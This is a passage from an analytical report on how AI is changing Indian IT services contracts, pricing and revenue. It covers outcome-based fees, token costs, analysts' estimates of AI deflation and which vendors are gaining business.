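The client and vendor may also disagree about who caused a result. In the insurer's maintenance contract from the previous section, the vendor earns a bonus of $200,000 for each day it takes off the average time to settle a claim, up to five days. If the vendor cuts the average from 20 days to 15 but the insurer then lays off some claims staff, the average might return to 18. The vendor would lose $600,000 a year even if its software worked perfectly. The contract could adjust the target for staff cuts, but the insurer might then blame the software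 for part of the delay.

A vendor can also improve the measured result without improving the service. Suppose 80% of claims are simple and take 10 days, while the other 20% are complex and take 60, so the average is 20 days. If the vendor's system sends examiners the simple claims first and leaves the complex ones waiting, the average for settled claims could fall to 10 days. The vendor would earn its full bonus while customers with complex claims waited longer. The insurer could prevent this by also measuring the age of open claims.

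A vendor's success can lead to another dispute, because the client may use the improved result as the new baseline. Cutting the average from 20 days to 15 earns the vendor $1 million a year. If the baseline stays at 20 days for five years, the vendor can spend up to $5 million on the improvement and still break even, but if the insurer resets it to 15 after one year, that limit falls to $1 million. A vendor that expects a reset may therefore hold back improvements or reveal them slowly.

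AI may bring such resets forward. Clients are increasingly revisiting contracts before their renewal dates because AI has reduced the time and staff the work needs, according to *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). A fixed baseline would protect the vendor's investment, but the insurer could be paying $1 million a year for an improvement that any vendor with a newer AI model could deliver. As a compromise, the two sides could agree at signing how much the baseline will tighten each year.

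### What studies of Indian contracts found

Banerjee and Duflo tested some of these ideas on Indian software contracts in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (2000), using data they collected on 230 projects by 125 firms. In their model, as the economist Ben Olken explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (2008), neither side knows how difficult a project is until work begins, and some vendors are more prone to overruns than others. If the project runs late, each side can blame the other, so the written contract gives limited protection.

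A fixed price makes the vendor pay for overruns, but it also gives the client a reason to misbehave, for example by presenting new requests as part of the original order. Vendors therefore prefer hourly billing, but clients accept it only from vendors they trust. Banerjee and Duflo's model predicts more hourly contracts for older firms, repeat clients and work for a parent company. They found that both the original contracts and the outcomes of later renegotiation varied with characteristics linked to reputation, even after accounting for differences between projects and clients.

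Renegotiation was common in a smaller survey of 48 contracts at firms in Technopark, a business park in Thiruvananthapuram. *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations* (Rathinam, 2004) found that the parties revised hours or costs in more than half of the cases, by an average of about 5% of spending across the sample. No firm reported a dispute. Complex and uncertain projects were more likely to use hourly billing. But the survey is weak evidence about large software systems, because the most common project took only 400 hours and about 30% of the contracts were for business and medical transcription.

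#### Profit and quality

Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, analysed 93 projects by a leading Indian vendor, 38 on time-and-materials contracts and 55 on fixed-price contracts (as corrected in their later erratum). They found that uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages helped explain which contract the parties chose, and that this choice affected the vendor's profit.

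Earlier research had found that vendors earned more on average from hourly work. In *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan (2008) asked whether vendors should therefore always prefer hourly contracts. They studied 93 projects from a leading Indian vendor, probably the same 93 as in the earlier research, and concluded that the vendor would prefer a fixed price for larger and longer projects with bigger teams.

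They attribute this to the vendor knowing its own abilities better than the client does. If the insurer expects the new claims system to take 100,000 hours but the vendor knows it can finish in 80,000, the vendor would make a profit of $1.4 million at a fixed price of $3 million, but only $800,000 with hourly billing. The vendor would prefer hourly billing, however, if employees were likely to leave the project, because their replacements would need time to learn the system and a fixed price would not cover those hours.

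Clients may get better software under a fixed price. Gopal and Koka studied 61 fixed-price and 44 hourly projects by a Bangalore vendor with about 5,000 employees. The fixed-price projects had higher quality but earned the vendor less. In *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, a related study of 100 projects, Gopal and Koka (2010) argued that vendors put better-trained staff on fixed-price work because they have the most to lose there.

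Trust still mattered after the parties had signed. When client and vendor were flexible about terms such as payment, testing and warranties, the vendor earned more on fixed-price projects and quality was higher on hourly projects. In each case, flexibility helped the side that carried more risk. The vendor earned less on projects for repeat clients. These clients may know its costs and bargain harder, which would fit the problem of tightening baselines, but the study did not test this.

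The vendor's own managers rated quality, which is a weakness, although their ratings were broadly consistent with defect counts for the 46 projects that had them. The vendor also didn't assign contracts at random, so the researchers used statistical corrections to separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the kind of project.

### Do these findings apply to AI-assisted work?

All of these studies compared hourly with fixed-price work. None measured what happens when a fee depends on the client's business results, so they are better evidence on who should bear overruns than on who should bear a failure to improve sales or settle claims faster.

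Vendors should still know more than their clients, and AI may increase that advantage because a vendor can see how much time AI agents save across dozens of clients, while each client sees only its own project. Vendors should therefore favour fixed prices where they expect AI to save the most time. Cognizant's shift towards fixed-price work since 2023 is consistent with this, but it could have other causes.

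The finding about quality may not carry over to work done with AI. A vendor that once put its best engineers on fixed-price projects might now use its best AI models on them too. But it can also save money by having people check less of the AI's code, and the resulting faults may appear only after the warranty ends. A longer warranty would give the vendor a stronger reason to check the code.

Generative AI could make staff turnover either less or more disruptive. An AI tool that explains unfamiliar code would help a new engineer take over. But if agents let 30 people do the work of 100, each departure could remove more of the team's knowledge of the system.

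Reputation may also be harder to judge. A vendor may have an excellent record of managing 100 engineers but little experience of managing 30 engineers and many AI agents. EY's *AI is redefining IT services, but earnings quality is the real test* warns that past experience may not be enough to estimate the effort, risk or shared savings in a results-based contract. By Banerjee and Duflo's reasoning, firms without a record of AI-assisted work would have to accept more risk to win a client's trust. Reputation cannot explain every such deal, since HCLTech was already E.ON's partner when it reportedly agreed to work for a year without payment.

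The Forrester analyst Mahapatra expects AI to improve forecasts, which could make risk easier to price, but he also told Outlook Business that hourly billing remained dominant because projects were often unpredictable. AI also adds uncertainty, because a vendor that trusts its engineers' estimates of the time AI saves could set a five-year price too low. METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

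### Who pays for the AI?

Once an engineer is on the payroll, an extra hour of work costs the vendor little, but an AI agent usually runs up a bill for every task. That bill is

AI cost = tasks × tokens per task × price per token.

The price per token can fall while the total cost rises, because newer agents may read more files, make more attempts and check their work more often.

In the insurer's maintenance contract, AI saves 50,000 hours a year. The earlier example assumed 40 billion tokens at $5 per million, which cost $200,000, or $4 per saved hour. The next table shows what each side gains or loses from one saved hour, assuming the freed engineers move to other paid work.

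| Contract | Who pays for tokens | Client's gain per saved hour | Vendor's gain per saved hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | Client | $26 | −$10 |
| Time and materials | Vendor | $30 | −$14 |
| Fixed price | Vendor | $0 | $16 |
| Fixed price | Client | −$4 | $20 |

The two sides together gain $16 in every case. But if the vendor bills by the hour and also pays for the AI, it loses $14 for each hour the tool saves, so it has an incentive to limit use of the tool. A client on an hourly contract should therefore pay for the tokens itself. Under a fixed price, the vendor should pay, because if the client paid, the vendor would use tokens freely to reduce its own costs.

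A vendor that pays for AI under a guaranteed price also bears the risk that usage will grow. If the saved hours are worth $1 million a year to the vendor and its AI bill is $200,000, a fivefold rise in token use at the same price per token would raise the bill to $1 million and leave no saving. The vendor could limit its use of AI agents, but it would then need more engineers to keep its promises. Tech Mahindra saw a similar risk in rivals' long guarantees on hardware prices.

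The client and vendor can share the risk of high token costs by agreeing on a token budget and splitting any cost above it. They could also link the fee to published AI prices, but the vendor would still bear the extra cost if each task needed more tokens. The vendor should be free to choose a cheaper model, but the contract should include a separate quality test so that the vendor doesn't save money by delivering worse work.

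There is little public evidence on how vendors and clients divide the bills for AI tokens. *Accenture's $29 Claude cap raises a question for Indian IT* (Business Today, October 2026) reports that Accenture has capped its use of Claude and that rising token bills are making companies rethink their budgets and pricing. The cap suggests that Accenture bears at least some of the cost, since a vendor that charged clients for every token would have less need to limit use.

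Clients that choose Cognizant's token-based pricing pay more when the AI agents use more tokens. Under Coforge's monthly subscriptions, Coforge would bear the cost of any extra usage until it could raise its price, unless the contract limits usage. Vendors have not said how much of their AI spending they recover from clients, so it is too early to say which approach will become standard.

### Are signed orders still a good guide to revenue?

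Investors use signed orders to judge a vendor's future revenue. Total contract value is the revenue a contract should bring over its term, and backlog is the part the vendor has yet to earn. Fees that depend on results make both figures less certain.

The contracts in this table would each be worth $30 million over five years if the vendor received the planned $6 million a year.

| Contract | What happens | Revenue over five years |
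|---|---|---|
| $5m a year plus a bonus of up to $1m | Results never improve | $25.0m |
| Gain-sharing with an equal split | AI saves $1.5m a year from the start | $26.3m |
| Fixed price | Client reopens the contract after two years and wins a 20% cut | $26.4m |
| Time and materials | AI cuts the hours by 25% from the start | $22.5m |

Hourly contracts can also bring in much less than expected, but investors need only a forecast of hours to assess them. For a results-based contract, they also need a forecast of the client's performance.

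Under the gain-sharing contract, the vendor receives less revenue because AI is working, but its profit can still rise. Lower revenue under the bonus contract means that the vendor has missed its targets.

EY recommends separating contracted revenue from revenue that depends on performance. It also warns that vendors may record revenue before they collect the cash, because clients increasingly pay at later stages of a project. This would make cash flow a useful check on reported growth. EY does not estimate the size of either problem, and it sells the kind of financial review it recommends. However, its reasoning is consistent with the delayed payments described in the previous section.

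Renewals can also make a vendor's orders look strong while its revenue falls. If a client paying $6 million a year renews for five years at $4.5 million a year, a vendor that counts renewals as new orders can report $22.5 million of them, even though its yearly revenue from the contract falls by $1.5 million. An investor would need to know the old fee to see the decline.

### When should a client choose hourly billing?

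Hourly billing suits projects whose specifications are likely to change often, as Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss argue in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (2013). Under a fixed price, the client would have to negotiate every important change, and the vendor would have a strong bargaining position once work had begun.

A client may also prefer hourly billing when AI is improving quickly, because every hour saved lowers its bill immediately. To benefit, the client needs accurate records of hours and enough technical knowledge to recognise waste. It also needs a vendor that will use AI even though this reduces the vendor's revenue, which is more likely if the client can offer more work in return.

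Paying for results can cost too much. In the claims system example, the vendor wanted a success payment of $1.875 million to make up for a 20% chance of failure. Suppose it also adds $200,000 to the guaranteed part of the fee for bearing the risk, and a successful system would be worth $4 million to the insurer. The insurer then gains from the results-based contract only if the stronger incentive raises the chance of success from 80% to above about 89%. If success depends mainly on whether the insurer's own staff adopt the system, the vendor may be unable to raise the chance that much.

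Clients can combine forms of pricing within a project. Fink and colleagues examined 270 software contracts at a leading international bank and found that about a third were neither ordinary fixed-price nor hourly contracts. Some had an hourly rate with a maximum total price. This keeps the requirements flexible, limits the client's bill and gives the vendor a reason to control its costs as the bill approaches the maximum.

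Other contracts combine hourly and fixed-price work. In a common version, the client pays by the hour for requirements and design, then a fixed price for programming and testing. With AI, this arrangement could favour the vendor, because the vendor keeps the savings on programming, where the evidence that AI speeds up work is strongest. The client could get a better deal by asking several vendors to bid for the programming and testing once the design is finished.

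## How much revenue is being lost, and does new work replace it?

Most estimates put AI deflation at 2% to 4.5% of revenue a year. The large vendors still grew slightly in the first half of FY27, so if these estimates are right, other work has replaced what they lost. The share of that work that is new is harder to determine, because vendors decide for themselves what counts as AI revenue.

### Three parts of revenue growth

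A vendor's growth can be split into three parts:

revenue growth = change in the volume of existing work − AI deflation + new AI work.

The first part depends on how much ordinary maintenance, development and back-office work clients order. AI deflation lowers what they pay for that work. New AI work means projects that clients would not have ordered without AI, such as an AI agent that answers questions from an insurer's customers.

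The same total can come from very different combinations. All three of these imaginary vendors grow by 2.5%.

| | Volume of existing work | AI deflation | New AI work | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy deflation, strong AI sales | +2.0% | −3.5% | +4.0% | +2.5% |
| Mild deflation, modest AI sales | +2.0% | −1.5% | +2.0% | +2.5% |
| Clients cut ordinary projects | −1.0% | −0.5% | +4.0% | +2.5% |

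Vendors publish their total growth, and some publish their AI revenue. Outsiders have to estimate the rest.

### Estimates of AI deflation

In September 2025, Jefferies estimated that AI productivity gains could reduce revenue from existing IT services by 20% between FY25 and FY30, Outlook Business reported. That is about 4.4% a year.

Jefferies appears to have based its 20% figure on the productivity gains it expected in each type of service, which ranged from 5% in consulting to about 35% in business process work. If a vendor earned half its revenue from applications, a quarter from infrastructure, 15% from business process work and 10% from consulting, the gains would average about 15%. To reach 20%, Jefferies must have assumed that the gains would grow, that business process work had a larger share, or that prices would fall by more than the work saved.

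Kotak Institutional Equities produced the most widely repeated estimate of spring 2026. Its April base case was deflation of 3.5%, lasting two to three years (The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range-bound at 3 per cent*). In July, Kotak moved its assumption to the upper end of a 3–3.5% range because AI models were improving at software work faster than it had expected (The Tribune's *IT sector likely to see weak 1QFY27*). This was a smaller change than it sounds, since 3.5% was already its base case.

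It is unclear whether Kotak's figure includes revenue from new AI work. The Tribune describes it as a fall in prices. But Multibagg AI's *AI deflation*, a summary of press coverage, describes it as a net yearly loss for FY27 to FY29, after new AI projects have offset part of the fall. If the figure is net, fees are falling by more than 3.5% a year, and adding AI revenue to it would count some of that revenue twice.

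#### HCLTech's figures

HCLTech was the first large vendor to publish an estimate of the decline. Its chief executive, C Vijayakumar, said on the *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that about 40% of the industry's work, in services such as application support, infrastructure operations and customer support, could shrink by 3–5% a year for a few years.

A 3–5% fall in 40% of the work is a 1.2–2% fall in the total, though Kotak described it as deflation of 3–5% for the industry. Vijayakumar also put the effect on HCLTech's own portfolio at 2–3%. If he meant the whole portfolio, at least 60% of HCLTech's revenue must come from the services at risk. That is plausible for a firm strong in infrastructure management, but he may have meant only the part of the portfolio that AI disrupts.

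His figures are also for how much revenue will shrink, which is not quite the same as deflation, the fall in the fee for the same work. If clients order 2% more of a service and its revenue still falls by 4%, that fee has dropped by about 6%.

#### Comparing the estimates

Nomura estimated that AI deflation would reduce revenue by 3–4% in FY27, webindia123 reported on 1 December 2026. The table shows the estimates on one scale.

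| Estimate | Date | As published | Yearly rate | Total if it lasted five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | September 2025 | 20% of existing revenue, FY25 to FY30 | 4.4% | 20% |
| HCLTech, industry | April 2026 | 3–5% a year on 40% of the work | 1.2–2% | 6–9% |
| HCLTech, own portfolio | April 2026 | 2–3% a year | 2–3% | 10–14% |
| Kotak | April 2026 | 3.5% a year | 3.5% | 16% |
| Nomura | December 2026 | 3–4% in FY27 | 3–4% | 14–18% |

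The last column is only for comparison. The deflation Kotak estimates would remove about 10% of revenue if it lasted three years, but Nomura expects the effect to start easing in 2027.

In March 2026, HSBC estimated AI deflation at 14–16% and expected stronger demand to offset most of it, according to *AI Deflation Hits Indian IT, But Strong US Demand Offers Relief* (2026). Spread over four or five years, the deflation would also be about 3–4% a year.

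Nomura's estimate is consistent with its figures for renewals. The midpoint of its range for renewal discounts is 12.5 percentage points higher than before AI. If a quarter of a vendor's revenue comes up for renewal each year, the extra discount costs it about 3.1% of revenue a year. Nomura may have calculated its estimate differently.

The estimates are not fully independent, so their similarity is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Brokers talk to the same executives and read each other's research, and Kotak cited HCLTech's figure in the same report as its own. None of the estimates comes from measuring what a large sample of clients paid for the same work before and after renewal.

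Brokers also publish these estimates to help investors choose shares to trade, and they earn money from the trading. Kotak's estimate came with advice to buy Infosys and sell HCLTech, Multibagg AI reported. Since then, HCLTech has raised its growth forecast and Infosys has cut its. Kotak was also too optimistic about Infosys earlier in April, when it expected the firm to forecast 3–5% growth for FY27 (FinTech BizNews' *IT Services* (2026)). By October, Infosys was forecasting 1–2%.

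Vendors have the opposite interest, since a low figure reassures their shareholders. HCLTech's shares fell by nearly 11% after its April results and outlook.

### What counts as AI revenue?

Three of the four largest Indian vendors published an AI figure for the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

| Firm | AI revenue | Share of the firm's revenue |
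|---|---|---|
| TCS | $3.1 billion, annualised | Just over 10% |
| Infosys | Share only | 10.5% |
| HCLTech | $219 million in the quarter, or $876 million annualised | About 6% |
| Wipro | No comparable figure | |

TCS's $3.1 billion in AI revenue is an annualised figure, which is usually one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. TCS therefore earned about $775 million from AI in the quarter and has not yet earned $3.1 billion in a year.

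HCLTech's share is lower partly because it counts only what it calls "Advanced AI". This includes building and running AI data centres, designing specialised chips, and providing AI for physical equipment such as cameras and machines. One such contract, to build and operate AI data centres for a technology company, is worth more than $100 million. Vijayakumar said nearly all of HCLTech's FY26 deals had some AI component, so a firm that counted every contract involving AI could report a far higher share.

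Industry totals suggest that TCS and Infosys use fairly broad definitions of AI revenue. The Core's *AI dampens tech hiring in India* reported that Nasscom put the Indian technology sector's AI revenue at $10–12 billion. That is only 3–4% of the sector's $315 billion total, but the total includes hardware and GCCs, so the large vendors could reasonably have a higher share. However, the brokerage CLSA, citing its own estimates and IDC's, expects generative AI to double its share of all IT services spending to 11% by 2029. TCS and Infosys are already close to that level, so they may be well ahead of the market or counting work that IDC would leave out.

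### Does new work fill the gap?

If AI work makes up 10% of a vendor's revenue and grows by 40% in a year, it adds four percentage points to the vendor's growth. That would more than offset deflation of 3.5%.

But some of that growth may be existing work relabelled as AI. Suppose a vendor maintains a bank's software for $10 million a year, then renews the contract at $8 million a year and introduces AI agents. If the vendor now counts the contract as AI work, its annual AI revenue rises by $8 million while its total revenue falls by $2 million. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) also raises the question of whether AI is creating demand or replacing traditional services.

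If half of the growth in AI revenue is relabelled, AI adds only two points instead of four, and the vendor loses more to deflation than it gains. In general, new work covers the loss if

s × g × (1 − q) > d,

where s is AI's share of revenue, g is its growth rate, q is the share of that growth that is relabelled, and d is AI deflation. With s at 10% and d at 3.5%, AI revenue has to grow by 35% a year if none of the growth is relabelled, and by 70% if half of it is.

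#### Infosys

Infosys' AI revenue grew much faster than that, by 29% in one quarter, while its total revenue grew by 1.2%. AI made up 10.5% of revenue at the end of the quarter, and its growth added about 2.4 percentage points to total growth, so revenue from everything else must have shrunk by about 1.3%.

The next table splits Infosys' growth into the three parts. It assumes AI deflation of 3.5% a year, or about 0.9% a quarter, which is a broker's estimate for the industry, not a figure from Infosys.

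| | All AI growth is new work | Half is relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| New AI work | +2.4% | +1.2% |
| AI deflation | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| Volume of existing work | −0.3% | +0.9% |
| Total growth | +1.2% | +1.2% |

If all of Infosys's AI revenue was new, clients were ordering slightly less ordinary work. If half of it was existing work relabelled as AI, orders for ordinary work were growing by almost 4% a year. Infosys complained of weak volumes in October, which fits the first case better and is some evidence that most of its AI revenue is new. But one quarter is a short period, and acquisitions or the start of a few large projects could change the result.

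#### HCLTech

HCLTech's quarterly AI revenue rose by 78% year on year to $219 million, an increase of about $96 million (Prokerala's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore*, 2026). Its total quarterly revenue rose from $3,644 million (Outlook Business' *HCLTech Q2 Profit Remains Flat at ₹4,235 Crore*) by 2.2%, or about $80 million (HCLTech, 2026). Revenue from everything else therefore fell by about $16 million, or 0.5%.

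India Business News' *HCLTech Shares Plunge 11% Amid Weak Outlook Despite AI Growth* reported that Vijayakumar said in April that new services had already offset more than two-thirds of HCLTech's deflation. The later figures support him, since AI revenue added 2.6 points of growth over the year, about as much as the 2–3% he expected HCLTech to lose. HCLTech's narrow definition also makes relabelling less likely, because a contract to design chips is hard to confuse with software maintenance. But revenue from HCLTech's own software products fell by 4.1% in FY26, so the decline in non-AI revenue may have little to do with AI deflation.

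His forecast for the whole industry is more optimistic. Besides the 40% of work that may shrink, he said that 55% could grow by about 10% a year with the help of AI, including data, cloud and cybersecurity services. The remaining 5%, which exists only because of AI, was growing by 30%. Taking 4% as the rate of shrinkage gives

0.40 × (−4%) + 0.55 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.4%.

Almost all of this growth comes from the middle group, because the 1.5 points added by pure AI work roughly cancel the loss in the first group. IT services worldwide grew by only 3.1% in 2025, according to Gartner figures that Kotak cites. If Vijayakumar is right about the other two groups, the middle one would have grown by less than 6% that year. The industry's growth may depend more on demand for data, cloud and security work than on sales of AI agents.

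#### Shorter projects

New AI revenue can also be less durable than the revenue it replaces. The brokerage Anand Rathi found that most AI projects were short and focused on deployment, according to ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026). For example, a vendor that replaces a five-year maintenance contract worth $6 million a year with one-year AI projects has to sell $6 million of new projects every year to bring in the same $30 million.

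Some vendors want more small, short AI deals because these earn better margins than traditional contracts, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026). Venu Lambu, chief executive of the vendor LTM (formerly LTIMindtree), said that competitors were fighting for large traditional deals at a price that "becomes a bit unmanageable".

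### Large contracts and missing small ones

Signed contracts have held up better than revenue. TCS signed contracts worth $9.6 billion in the September quarter, slightly more than in most recent quarters. AI brought in $775 million, which was more than 10% of the quarter's revenue, so total revenue was less than $7.8 billion. The contracts TCS signed were therefore worth at least 23% more than its revenue, which grew by only 0.5%.

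This is partly because a contract brings in its revenue over several years and may replace one that is about to end. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) adds that many large contracts move work from several vendors to one, or promise to cut the client's costs. The company that wins such a deal can benefit even as the industry's total revenue falls.

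For example, a client might spend $30 million a year, split equally between three vendors, then give all the work to one of them for five years at $22.5 million a year. The winner reports a contract worth $112.5 million, and its revenue rises by $12.5 million a year. The other two lose $20 million a year between them, so the industry's revenue falls by $7.5 million a year.

Clients are ordering fewer small projects. Phil Fersht, who runs HfS Research, told Business Standard that consulting, data projects and small modernisation jobs had historically driven growth. Clients now examine these projects much more closely, partly because AI has changed what they think the work should cost. A vendor can win a $1 billion contract and still grow slowly if it has few small projects alongside it.

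Outsiders have little data to check this. Infosys and Cognizant publish contract values only for large deals. Wipro also publishes the total for all its deals, and large deals made up only $674 million of the $2.6 billion it signed in the September quarter. Its chief executive, Srini Pallia, agreed that small deals were harder to find but denied that they were a weakness for Wipro. Even so, Wipro's revenue was flat that quarter, and the company expected it to change by between −1.5% and +0.5% in the next.

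Contract values can also stay flat while the amount of work rises. HCLTech signed $9.3 billion of new business in FY26, the same as the year before, and Vijayakumar said this was "in spite of" AI deflation. If prices for the same work had fallen by 20% (an illustrative figure), HCLTech would have needed to sell 25% more work to reach the same total.

### Results in the first half of FY27

FY27 began slowly. Anand Rathi put the median growth of the large Indian vendors in the June quarter at about 0.35% from the previous quarter, an annual rate of about 1.4%. These figures are in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange-rate changes.

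The September quarter was somewhat better. HCLTech grew by 2.3%, Infosys by 1.2% and TCS by 0.5%. HCLTech raised the lower end of its FY27 forecast from 1% to 2.5% and kept the upper end at 4%. Business Standard called Tech Mahindra the standout, with growth of 7.2%, apparently compared with a year earlier.

Banks and insurers provided much of this growth. Revenue from financial clients rose by 7.1% at HCLTech, 4.6% at Tech Mahindra, 3.9% at TCS and 1.3% at Wipro. These clients have a lot of old software and repetitive paperwork, so they should be among the first to benefit from AI. Their growing spending is evidence that clients who adopt AI still need vendors, at least in the short term, but it does not show what they pay for each piece of work.

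Revenue growth looks much stronger in rupees than in dollars. HCLTech's September-quarter revenue rose by 11.5% over the year in rupees but by 2.2% in dollars, because each dollar bought about 9% more rupees. An investor who reads only the rupee figures might miss any damage from AI.

Acquisitions also inflate reported growth. Anand Rathi found that in the June quarter nearly every large vendor had added to its growth through acquisitions or investment. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy, a partner at the advisory firm Catalincs, told Business Standard in October that growth without acquisitions remained weak at all but one or two companies.

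### What do analysts expect?

Most forecasters expect slow growth for another year or more, followed by a recovery.

| Forecaster | Date | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| ICRA | February 2026 | Dollar revenue grows by 2–3% in FY26 and 3–4% in FY27 |
| Crisil Ratings | July 2026 | Growth stays muted in FY27 and FY28 |
| CLSA | August 2026 | New AI work could outweigh deflation by FY30, with growth in the mid- to high single digits by FY31 |
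| Systematix | November 2026 | Deflation may intensify at first, but new AI demand outpaces it in the long term |
| Nomura | December 2026 | Deflation starts to ease within two to three quarters, and growth improves in FY28 |

ICRA's *Indian IT Services Industry* (2026) covers 15 companies, including mid-sized ones, and its FY27 growth forecast now looks a little high for the largest. Infosys expects growth of 1–2%, and only the top of HCLTech's range reaches 4%. The credit rating agency Brickwork forecasts 6%, but for the wider technology sector, according to Prokerala's *Indian IT sector's revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026).

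The long-term optimism rests mainly on new demand. Systematix expects cheaper AI to make more uses worthwhile, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). If an agent saves an insurer $2 on each claim but uses $3 of tokens, the insurer has no reason to install it. Once the tokens cost $1, the insurer may pay a vendor to connect the agent to its systems. The argument is reasonable, but cheaper and better AI also reduces the work needed for existing contracts, and Systematix doesn't say when new demand will exceed that loss.

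Nomura expects AI-related business to rise from about 10% of the sector's revenue to 15–20% by the end of FY28. If total revenue grew by 5% over that period, revenue from everything else would fall by about 1–7%. The traditional business could therefore shrink even if the sector's growth speeds up as Nomura forecasts.

Forecasters disagree about when the damage will peak. The brokerage Sharekhan (2026) argued in March that the full effect on earnings would come only in FY28 and later, as contracts came up for renewal. Nomura thinks much of the business has already gone through a round of price cuts. Both could be partly right if the yearly drag on revenue peaks in FY27 but the lost profit keeps adding up.

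Kotak considers the deflation cyclical and expects new work in data systems, AI agents and AI governance to follow. Baroda eTrade (2026) instead calls the disruption structural and compares it to the shift of IT work to low-cost countries between 1995 and 2005. Some leading vendors lost much of their business in that period, while Accenture and, to a lesser extent, Capgemini adapted and thrived. The comparison suggests that some of today's leaders might not recover even if the industry does.

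### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

The slowdown began before coding agents were widely used, and global market growth had already fallen to 4% in 2023. Crisil describes the Indian industry's weak growth as a four-year slowdown that AI is making worse, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026).

In the March quarter of 2025, revenue fell from the previous quarter at all the large Indian vendors, for the first time since June 2020. Kotak linked this to delayed projects and cautious spending as clients waited for US tariff announcements, according to Business Today's *Coforge, Tech Mahindra, TCS, Infosys among top IT stock picks* (2025). Manufacturers and retailers, which depend heavily on trade, cut back the most. AI deflation would not explain that pattern, because its effect should depend more on the type of service than on the client's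 exposure to tariffs.

In an earlier update, *IT Services*, ICRA expected growth of 2–3% in FY26 and blamed the slow growth on economic conditions in the main markets. In February 2026 it kept that forecast but also blamed uncertainty about generative AI. AI may have become a larger cause while other conditions improved, or analysts may have become more likely to mention it.

In 2026, war in the Middle East added to the uncertainty and raised energy prices. Kotak cited both the conflict and the savings that vendors pass on to clients as reasons for weak revenue in the June quarter. HCLTech's March-quarter revenue rose 4.9% year on year in the US but fell 2.9% in Europe, where Vijayakumar said geopolitical tensions were already hurting growth. AI can do the same work on both continents, so it probably explains little of that gap. However, ICRA had found Europe more resilient than the US over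 the preceding quarters.

Some losses come from individual clients. HCLTech expected two American customers with business problems of their own to reduce its FY27 growth by almost half a percentage point, a sizeable loss for a firm forecasting growth of 1–4%.

#### AI can also reduce demand

AI can slow a vendor's growth without making any of its work cheaper. Kotak argues that clients are spending their extra money on AI chips, models and software instead of services. According to the Gartner figures it cites, total technology spending grew 10.9% in 2025 and is forecast to grow 13.4% in 2026, compared with 3.1% and 4.2% for IT services. Jefferies suggested in 2025 that clients may also postpone projects because they fear better AI will soon make the work obsolete. Both effects would appear in the three-part formula as a lower volume of existing work, so an analyst could easily mistake them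 for ordinary weak demand.

CLSA found no evidence that AI had led large companies to make major cuts to their services budgets or large deals, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). This doesn't contradict Kotak, because a services budget can grow by 3% a year even if it would have grown by 5% without competition from AI chips and software. CLSA also warns that services could lose some global AI spending to hardware and software.

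#### A rough check

IT services worldwide grew by an average of 5% a year over the past decade and by 3% in 2025, according to Kotak. If AI deflation had been 3.5% in 2025, as Kotak expects for Indian firms in FY27, and nothing else had changed, growth would have dropped to 1.5%. Either the deflation was smaller in 2025, or new work replaced at least 1.5 points of it, and more if weak budgets and tariffs also reduced growth. This comparison applies an estimate for Indian firms to worldwide growth, so it gives only a sense of scale.

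The causes also reinforce each other, so no calculation can divide the slowdown neatly between them. A client under pressure from tariffs has a stronger reason to demand savings from AI, and a vendor with idle engineers is more likely to agree. AI, tariffs and competition would each explain part of the resulting price cut.

The most useful evidence would be the fees for a large set of contracts before and after renewal, adjusted for changes in the work. Vendors have this information but usually keep it confidential. There is good evidence that AI is lowering fees, but without the contract data, its share of the slowdown remains uncertain.

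## Which firms are gaining and losing business?

Persistent Systems and Coforge, two mid-sized vendors, are growing much faster than the four largest Indian firms. But most of Coforge's recent growth came from acquisitions, and the two firms are too small to explain the slowdown at TCS or Infosys. Vendors also lose work to clients that do it themselves and may face new competition from AI companies, though there are few figures for either.

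### Why a large workforce counts for less

Large projects used to favour vendors that could supply thousands of engineers at short notice. Suppose a project needs 2,500 engineers, and 5% of each vendor's staff are free to start. A vendor with 350,000 employees, about as many as Cognizant, has 17,500 people available. A vendor with 36,000, about as many as Coforge had in March 2026, has 1,800, so only the larger vendor can take the project. If AI reduces the team to 1,500, both vendors can take it, and the larger one's 16,000 other free engineers give it no advantage.

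Some valuable contracts already need only small teams. On its July call, Coforge said it had taken over one client's work from another vendor in less than four months. The contract was worth $158 million, and Coforge said it now had just over 300 people on the account.

Persistent's chief executive, Sandeep Kalra, told Reuters that revenue alone no longer shows whether a firm can handle large projects, and that AI was helping Persistent win larger deals than before, Deccan Chronicle reported. Coforge's head, Sudhir Singh, said the industry must move from "scale-of-people" to "scale-of-intelligence", but Coforge still grows by hiring. Excluding its acquisition of the engineering firm Encora, its workforce grew by 3.3% in the June quarter and its revenue by 1.1%. It may have been hiring for contracts that had not yet started.

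Size still helps in some deals. A client that moves work from three vendors to one needs a firm that can do all of it, and a large vendor can more easily wait a year for payment.

### Why smaller firms can cut prices more readily

Phil Fersht of HfS Research told Reuters that many clients now want pilot projects quickly, and that smaller firms win them by sending in senior leaders early and pricing flexibly. Smaller firms also risk less by offering a low price, because they have fewer existing clients who might ask for the same discount.

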